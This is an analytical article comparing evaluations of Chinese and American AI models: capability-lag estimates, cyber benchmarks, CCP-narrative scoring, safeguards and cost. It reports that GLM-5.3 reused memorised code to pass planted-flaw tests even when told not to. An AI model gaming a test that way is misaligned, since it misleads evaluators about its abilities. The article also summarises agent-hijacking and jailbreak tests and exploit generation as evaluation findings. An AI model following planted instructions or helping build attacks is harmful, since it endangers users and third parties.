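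In this calculation the five domains have equal weight, as do the benchmarks within each domain. ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, therefore counts as much as the three mathematics tests together.

CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. Only differences have a meaning, since adding 100 to every model and every task would change nothing. A difference of 400 points means that the odds of solving a task are ten times as high, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so the ratio of their odds is

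10<sup>460/400</sup> ≈ 14

If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 per cent of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. Dividing those odds by 14 gives V4 Pro odds of about 0.64 to 1, or a 39 per cent chance of solving the task. By the same calculation, V4 Pro has an 88 per cent chance on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99 per cent of the time, and a 7 per cent chance on one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

The gap in odds is much narrower than fourteenfold on the eight benchmarks where GPT-5.5 scored below 100 per cent, mainly because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent and V4 Pro 46, an odds ratio of a little over four. If GPT-5.5 solved half of a benchmark's tasks 99 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time, and its odds were fourteen times V4 Pro's on every task, GPT-5.5 would average about 75 per cent and V4 Pro about 47.

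### How a score becomes a date

The gap in months comes from finding the American model that scored about 800 when it was released. That model was GPT-5, which came out eight months before V4 Pro. CAISI also plots the scores of each country's frontier models against their release dates and fits a straight line to each set. According to NIST, the American line tends to run about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

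If GPT-5's score was also about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. That margin covers only chance variation in the results on these benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks is by far the larger source of uncertainty, since others might have given a different answer.

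A lag in months does not show how far the leader has advanced, as in the earlier example of an intelligence recursion. V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, a threefold difference in the odds, and 460 points behind GPT-5.5. Including GPT-5.5 more than doubled the gap in points, but the lag was eight months either way because V4 Pro still matched GPT-5.

At a steady pace the two measures are connected by a simple product:

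gap in points = leader's speed in points per month × lag in months

Suppose the leader gains 30 points a month and the follower is always eight months behind. The gap is 240 points, and the leader's odds on a given task are about four times the follower's. If the leader speeds up to 60 points a month and the follower does the same eight months later, the gap grows to 480 points and the leader's odds to about 16 times the follower's, even though the lag is still eight months. Months are roughly the right unit for Aschenbrenner's question of how long the United States could pause, but points are more useful to an official who wants to know what the better system could do that the worse one couldn't. CAISI's straight lines make a speed-up even harder to see, because they are based on the assumption that each country progresses at a constant rate.

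### Why DeepSeek's own tests gave a better result

DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. False scores don't seem to explain the disagreement, because when CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly, it got the result DeepSeek had reported.

The difference lies in the choice of tests. V4 Pro comes within a point of Opus 4.6 or beats it on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests, but trails it by 14 to 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used are "semi-private", meaning that only a few outsiders may have seen them.

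Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern across many models. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories train their models to do well on public tests, possibly without meaning to. This probably explains much of V4 Pro's results, but not all of them, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

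DeepSeek's defenders could object that CAISI picked tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. That is the right procedure, but NIST cites no document from before the tests that would let an outsider confirm CAISI followed it. The eight-month figure uses all nine benchmarks, including those on which V4 Pro did well. NIST's chart comparing the two sets of tests is less balanced, because the only CAISI benchmarks it shows are ones on which V4 Pro lags.

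### How much rests on two benchmarks

Under the one-parameter model, if all AI models take the same tasks, each one's ability depends only on its weighted average score. The older AI models in CAISI's data took different tests, so this is only roughly true here, but it helps show where the gap comes from. With equal weight for each domain, GPT-5.5 averages 83 per cent and V4 Pro 63 per cent.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Share of the 20-point gap |
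|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 7.8 points |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 6.6 points |
| Software engineering | 2 | 4.1 points |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 1.1 points |
| Mathematics | 3 | 0.4 points |

More than 70 per cent of the gap comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, each the only benchmark in its domain. If all nine benchmarks had equal weight, the gap would be 14 points. Neither weighting is wrong. Weighting domains equally keeps three similar mathematics tests from dominating the result, but it gives two individual tests a great deal of influence.

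One of those two scores is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking challenges and used the item response model to predict its results on the rest. This works if the challenges that are hard for other models are also hard for V4 Pro. If its true score were 40 per cent instead of 32, the weighted average would rise by 1.6 points, which would shorten the lag by about three weeks. Estimating the missing results therefore matters less than the decision to use only one benchmark for the cyber domain.

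The mathematics tests hardly separate the models. In July CAISI published results for five models on the same three tests, and the best and worst scores on each test were at most four points apart. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models of its time, came last on one of them. On a test with 30 questions, one answer is worth 3.3 points. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so the prompt affected the score more than the choice among these five models did.

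CAISI found V4 Pro level with GPT-5 overall, but V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 had in December on all four benchmarks where CAISI has published figures for both. It scored 74 per cent against 63 on SWE-Bench Verified, 90 against 87 on GPQA, and 96 and 97 against 92 on two mathematics tests. Unless CAISI changed its set-up in between, V4 Pro must have done clearly worse than GPT-5 on some of the remaining tests. NIST's table of results has no column for GPT-5, so readers cannot check this.

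CAISI defends the one-parameter model as simple and good at predicting results. But the model assumes that ability is a single quantity, so an AI system that excels at math but cannot hack could get the same score as one that excels at hacking but cannot do math.

### GLM-5.2 and a change of yardstick

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That is a lag of six months overall and four months in cyber, though CAISI doesn't give the lags in months. CAISI calculated the cyber result using only cyber tests.

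Like DeepSeek, Z.ai had claimed more for its model than CAISI found, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42 per cent on the private PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60 per cent.

CAISI estimated the gap at eight months in May and six in July, but it changed its benchmark suite in between, so the lower figure may not mean the gap narrowed. It removed abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's two worst domains, and added a second cyber benchmark, ExploitBench. The overall score in July covered four domains. CAISI's report does not explain the change in the suite.

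The two Chinese models are hard to tell apart on most of the tests that both took:

| Domain (average of its benchmarks) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 59% | 59% |
| Science and knowledge | 82% | 83% |
| Mathematics | 96% | 97% |
| Cyber (CTF-Archive-Diamond only) | 32%, imputed | 39% |

Yet V4 Pro matched an American model from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 matched one from December. Unless small differences elsewhere added up, the four-month difference comes from GLM-5.2's better hacking, the missing abstract-reasoning domain, or both. CAISI has published no score for GLM-5.2 in that domain and no revised lag for V4 Pro, so the two lags cannot show that China was catching up. Committing to a suite before one evaluation does not solve this problem, because CAISI would have to keep some tests the same from one evaluation to the next or report results on both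 the old and new suites.

The July chart was also no longer limited to publicly released models, and CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Including it raises the American frontier but does not change GLM-5.2's match with GPT-5.2.

### Other estimates of the lag

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The higher figure comes from attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because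 it has few simulated networks.

The British and American evaluators thus reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking skills, using mostly different tests. This is the best confirmation so far of any CAISI capability finding. The evidence on V4 Pro is less consistent. AISI put it five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

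AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so its figures suggest that the gap narrowed. It adds that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Such effort can make a large difference. In April 2026 the research firm Lyptus measured the length of the hacking tasks, in hours of an expert's time, that models could complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus let it process ten million tokens per task instead of two million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. CAISI allowed about one million on its hacking challenges, by its own weighted count. Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind the best closed ones. It also found that the length of task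 models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 scores as high on Epoch's index of cyber ability as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

Among the broader estimates, thezvi's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* argues for a gap of four to seven months by public release date. The blogger treats benchmark scores as a ceiling because open models like GLM-5.2 are almost always worse in use than their scores suggest. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated a gap of three to six months for open-weight models. Two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months.

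| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder (Lyptus) | April 2026 | Open models, length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| NIST | May 2026 | V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| Hindustan Times (Tveit Ihle) | Before GLM-5.2 | Chinese models, public tests | 4–6 months |
| Hindustan Times (Tveit Ihle) | Before GLM-5.2 | Chinese models, private tests | 8–10 months |
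| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four domains | 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months, from release dates |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Tom's Hardware (Mozilla) | September 2026 | Open-weight models | 3–6 months |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. The highest come from private or broad tests, and the lowest come from public tests or tests of single skills. Several also compare open-weight models with closed ones, instead of Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same as long as the best open-weight models are Chinese, but China has closed models too. All the figures are based on release dates, so they leave out systems that either side is holding back.

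The nine-month figure from November is a forecast, not a measurement, and it assumes that new American restrictions will slow Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware supports the figure with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that lowered the Chinese scores somewhat, so part of the widening may come from another change in how the gap is measured. Tom's Hardware also describes the Epoch result as a gap in intelligence, but that result covers only cyber capabilities.

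### GLM-5.3, the hard case

AISI warned in July that its lag estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the leap in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. Z.ai, an American competitor and CAISI all rated the model's cyber ability highly, but no single lag fits the evidence.

According to Axios, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 84.5 per cent of CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai reported that it trailed both on ExploitBench. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from *post-training*, the refinement that follows the first, very expensive stage of training. Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says that it grew faster than expected. But the company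 had also let the model practise cyber tasks to improve it, so probably only the speed of the gain was a surprise.

The most detailed American results come from Anthropic, which compares GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Mythos Preview scored 6 per cent and Kimi K3 zero.

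Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if governments or customers turned against open ones, but it was admitting that a free Chinese model had nearly matched a system it had considered too dangerous for general release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills approach the state of the art, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

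Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment that NIST's CAISI published on 17 September 2026, which ranks GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI, too, found the model able to automate attacks at a level similar to Mythos. This was CAISI's sixth assessment of a Chinese model and followed two in July.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no American laboratory to promote, published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Z.ai had claimed the same improvement.

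The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 differently, on 13 attacks that each required many dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once. According to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. Although the comparison is loose because the scenarios differed, the gap is still large.

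| What the test asks for | GLM-5.3 compared with American models |
|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by Z.ai's account |
| Turning one flaw into an attack (ExploitBench) | About level with Mythos Preview, four months older |
| Epoch's index of cyber ability | Level with the frontier of 6–7 months earlier |
| Carrying out a long attack (Irregular) | 3 of 13 scenarios, against nearly all for the best closed models |

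The lead is larger on tests that more closely resemble a whole attack. AISI had found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which did better on short tasks than on networks.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust the highest scores. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed without understanding the flaw. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to. CyberGym uses known flaws, so memory could inflate scores there too. But Irregular had seen closed models use their memory in the same way, so the effect on the gap between Chinese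 and American models could be small.

A model that lags by six months can still do harm. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes GLM-5.3 turning security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The danger to someone with an unprotected browser does not depend on how the attacking model compares with Anthropic's latest.

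### Distillation as an explanation

If Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, one would expect a lag of a few months, because the American model has to come out first and the copying takes time. A copy might also do well on familiar questions and worse on new ones, as Chinese models do.

The evidence that any particular model was distilled is thin. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. thezvi takes it for granted that GLM-5.2 learned from Claude. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Training that resembles public tests is a simpler explanation for a tendency to do better on them.

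GLM-5.3 doesn't fit the distillation theory very well. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, which should have made its outputs hard to collect, yet Z.ai nearly matched it on ExploitBench within about four months. A model can learn hacking without the outputs of an American model by practicing on cyber tasks, where a computer can check whether an attack works. Z.ai could have used distillation for GLM-5.3's general abilities and practice for its hacking.

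How the lag will change depends on its cause. If Chinese developers depend on American outputs, they can follow closely but will struggle to overtake, and American companies can lengthen the lag by guarding their models. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was struggling with such measures. If the real constraint is computing power, export controls will have more effect. The Commerce Department was tightening its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed releases because it lacked chips. Tom's Hardware cites both restrictions as reasons to expect a lag of nine months. If the lag does reach nine months, it will be impossible to tell from that figure alone which restriction worked.

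## Comparing security, censorship and cost

A lag in months compares only what models can do. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI also measured how easily outsiders could misuse the models, how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives and how much they cost to run. DeepSeek did worse than the American models on all three. Each result depends on which American models CAISI chose and how it set them up.

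### Hijacking and jailbreaks

CAISI tested two kinds of attack. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker harms the user of an AI agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, so that it abandons the user's task. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that helps the user harm someone else by getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

To test for hijacking, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public testing framework, according to Tom's Hardware. In a simulation, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data that contains an attack. The test records whether the agent then carries out the attacker's task, NIST explains.

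NIST reported that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed malicious instructions 12 times as often on average as the American frontier models. This ratio doesn't show how often an agent fails, since it could mean 12 per cent against 1 or 60 per cent against 5. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives some of the underlying rates. The older R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for American models. That ratio is only about nine, but few companies would give their email to an agent that failed more than a third of the time. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

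These rates may make DeepSeek look slightly more secure than it is, because a weaker model can pass the test by trying to carry out the attacker's task and failing.

The models differed more in the jailbreak tests. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12 per cent for American ones. Those ranges probably come from a slightly different set of requests, because 94 per cent is just below the range for DeepSeek's models.

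Earlier in 2025, the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested six models with an automatic jailbreaking program and 50 harmful requests. SecurityWeek reported that DeepSeek's R1 was the only one that failed every time. The other five were American and included Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is open-weight. The result agrees with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek is easy to jailbreak, but Cisco sells products that protect AI models and benefits when people worry about them.

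### Did the models have the same safeguards?

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's online service. Ticong writes as if CAISI ran all seven models this way, but GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights, so CAISI must have reached them through an online service. Such a service can add *system-level safeguards*, which are filters outside the model that check requests and answers. *Model-level safeguards* are trained into the model and come with the weights.

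In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI says it ran the security and safeguard tests on American models with their system-level safeguards switched on, as the public gets them. It added no such safeguards to the Chinese models, because a company that hosts one of them itself gets none. If CAISI did the same in 2025, the closed American models it tested had filters that DeepSeek's models lacked.

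Filters could account for much of the gap. A filter that stopped 80 per cent of the malicious requests R1-0528 answers would reduce the share it answers from 94 per cent to 19 per cent. Matching the American rate of 8 per cent would require a filter that stopped more than 91 per cent of them.

Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one is a fair way to judge what a company gets when it downloads DeepSeek and adds nothing, but not which developer trained its model better. To compare the training, CAISI would need to test the American models with their filters off. In July 2026 it had such versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which it used to measure their capabilities. Neither comparison shows much about what a determined criminal could do with an open-weight model after removing its trained-in refusals.

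OpenAI's gpt-oss is the most useful American model for this comparison because companies can also host it without filters. NIST's summary gives no separate security figures for it, and the hijacking ratio compares DeepSeek with "U.S. frontier models", which may not include gpt-oss. If Ticong's range for jailbreaks covers all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 12 per cent of the malicious requests, and open weights alone could not explain DeepSeek's result.

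Other evidence on gpt-oss is mixed. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures. Cisco found that this version resisted single prompts fairly well, but that no open-weight model held up adequately over a longer conversation without extra controls. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models from China, the United States and France, including DeepSeek V3.1 and a smaller gpt-oss. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. A test that uses only single prompts could therefore make gpt-oss look safer than it is.

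### Agreement with Communist Party narratives

No standard test for CCP censorship existed, so CAISI built one. It asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. In its later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST defines the resulting "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with per question. An answer that agreed with two out of ten talking points would score 20 per cent.

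In 2025 DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American models. Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with 5 per cent of the talking points in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, while the American models agreed with 2 to 3 per cent. That is about twice the American rate in English and nearly five times in Chinese. The narratives appeared more than twice as often in Chinese as in English, although iHLS, a security news site, describes DeepSeek's behaviour as consistent across the two languages.

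The difference was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as R1-0528's, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so these scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones. The new scores suggest that an American company using Kimi to serve customers in English has a much smaller problem than one serving Chinese speakers, including those in the United States.

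The score also depends on who picks the talking points and who grades the answers, and NIST's two summaries name neither. A talking point can be true, as when the Chinese government says it has greatly reduced poverty. The 2025 summary counts only inaccurate and misleading narratives, but the definition in the Kimi evaluation does not mention accuracy.

Researchers often use another AI model to grade a model's answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which studies how Chinese and American models differ internally, put 30 neutrally worded questions to Chinese models and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to score the answers for censorship and agreement with the Chinese government. This method is fast and consistent, but the grader is made by an American competitor of the companies whose models are being tested.

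Models can also censor by refusing to answer. In January 2025 the testing company Promptfoo found that DeepSeek refused 85 per cent of 1,156 questions on topics such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A model that refuses to answer repeats no talking points, so it could score low on CAISI's test while being heavily censored. *R1dacted* (2025) counts both refusals and stock answers that praise China without addressing the question. It tested DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1. V3 censored far fewer of them, and most of its refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

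Ticong infers that the censorship is part of the model, not a filter on DeepSeek's website, because CAISI ran the weights locally. That is probably right for the weights CAISI tested, but a model's behaviour can change when someone else hosts or adapts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. R1's answers stood out from the group's, but those from an Amazon-hosted copy did not.

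The San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, when asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed that there was no evidence for them, while CTGT's model answered that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The new model did not always inherit the censorship, but it may still have inherited some of it. CTGT had built it for financial calculations and used it only for research. Still, officials who worry about Chinese ideas reaching Americans through adapted models would need to test those models.

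### A symmetrical test

Hartford objects that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. This is a good objection, because readers cannot tell from the results whether American models favour their own government in the same way. CAISI was following the AI Action Plan, whose instruction on censorship covers only Chinese models.

A symmetrical test would add questions about American history and foreign policy, paired with misleading claims by the US government, such as those about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Historians from other countries could choose the claims for both sides. Chinese and American models would answer every question in both Chinese and English, and graders would not know which model wrote each answer.

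CAISI's test cannot show whether the 2025 finding reflects a problem specific to Chinese models or a general tendency to favour the home government. The tendency would be general if American models repeated misleading American claims about as often as Chinese models repeated Chinese ones, and the problem would be specific to Chinese models if American models rarely repeated such claims from either government. The second result seems more likely, because a 2023 Chinese government directive requires developers to teach their models "core socialist values".

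The choice of comparison models also matters here. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that its results could have been different with Asian models as the baseline, and CAISI used only American models for comparison.

*Hawkish AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes closest to a symmetrical test because it put the same foreign-policy scenarios to models from the United States, France and China. DeepSeek-V3 tended to recommend more aggressive responses, especially in scenarios involving the United States, Britain or France. The finding about DeepSeek is more convincing because an American model could have come out worst, although an American think tank wrote the scenarios.

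### Why the cost comparison reversed

In 2025 GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-5, cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar results on 13 performance benchmarks. CAISI measured the cost of completing the tasks. According to Ticong, that included retries and tool use, which offset much of DeepSeek's price advantage. Hartford misreads the result as a claim about cost per token.

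MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reversed the comparison and wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35 per cent more. But if a task costs $1 with V3.1 and 65 cents with GPT-5-mini, V3.1 is 54 per cent more expensive.

CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because it performed at about V3.1's level. If the full GPT-5 had cost $2 for the same task, V3.1 would have been half its price, though also less capable. V3.1 could therefore be cheaper than GPT-5 and still more expensive than GPT-5-mini, and a buyer who needed only V3.1's level of ability would care about the comparison with GPT-5-mini. NIST's heading, "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", generalises from one DeepSeek model and one American model.

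In May 2026, by contrast, NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison because every other American model it considered performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

The developers' prices per million tokens help to explain why neither model always won:

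| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Cached input is text that the service has recently processed and can reuse. V4 Pro charges more than twice as much for new input but less for output, and only about a fifth as much for cached input. The cheaper model therefore depends on the job. These are invented jobs at the real prices, assuming that both models use the same number of tokens:

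| Job | New input | Cached input | Output | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a hard puzzle | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 7 cents | 9 cents |
| Summarise long documents | 200,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 37 cents | 17 cents |
| Work as an agent, rereading its notes | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 19 cents | 28 cents |

V4 Pro is about a third cheaper for the agent and more than twice as expensive for the summaries. The models also use different numbers of tokens, so CAISI ran them instead of relying on the price list.

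CAISI's rule for choosing a reference model is sensible, since a buyer would also look for the cheapest model that was good enough, but the cost result depends heavily on it. A looser definition of "significantly worse" might have allowed a cheaper American model that beat V4 Pro on cost. A rule based only on overall ability would have led CAISI to GPT-5, the model it thought V4 Pro most resembled, and could have produced a quite different result. V4 Pro's price also doesn't matter to a company that needs GPT-5.5's abilities.

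Two other choices affect the 2026 result. CAISI left out PortBench because its method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini. It also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the failed attempts that customers also pay for. If a model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs 20 cents on average. The omission matters little here because the two models had similar success rates, but it would favour the less reliable model if the rates differed more.

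### Chinese models or DeepSeek's models?

When the 2025 report came out, Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies concluded that Chinese models in general "are easier to subvert", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese developer. Its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ten months later lets us check his conclusion against another developer's model.

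GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, with four malicious tasks and three places to plant the instructions: emails, calendar events and documents. It picked the best attack for each model and situation on one set of scenarios, then measured the results on another. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Z.ai could have trained the model to resist known attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that kept developing new ones for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test was narrower, with one malicious task and five runs.

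Its safeguards against misuse were mixed:

- **Malicious cyber requests.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
- **Developing attacks as an agent.** On ten ExploitBench tasks, where the request did not sound malicious, it never refused.
- **Sensitive biology.** It answered more questions than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

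R1-0528 was willing to answer almost any malicious request, but by 2026 this was not true of every Chinese model. Reluctance to help with hacking still depended on how someone asked. CAISI and its British counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the same weakness as GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks.

The hijacking weakness was not unique to DeepSeek either, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese models it tested, which included Kimi K2.6. It is hard to say whether this has anything to do with their being Chinese:

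| | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, 2025 evaluation | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 | None |
| Open-weight models, 2025 evaluation | gpt-oss | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 |
| Closed models, 2026 security tests | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | None |
| Open-weight models, 2026 security tests | None | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 |

In 2026 every Chinese model was open-weight and ran without filters, while every American model was closed and had its developer's safeguards. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from nationality, openness or the filters. GLM-5.2 does show that a Chinese open-weight model can resist the usual hijacking attacks without added filters.

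Chinese tests also found large differences among Chinese developers. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's models with five others from China and ranked DeepSeek near the bottom for safety. Among models not trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-V3 was safer only than Doubao. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave unsafe answers to 26.6 per cent of prompts on average, the highest rate among the five. Testing only DeepSeek and QwQ would have given a much worse impression of Chinese AI than the full comparison supports.

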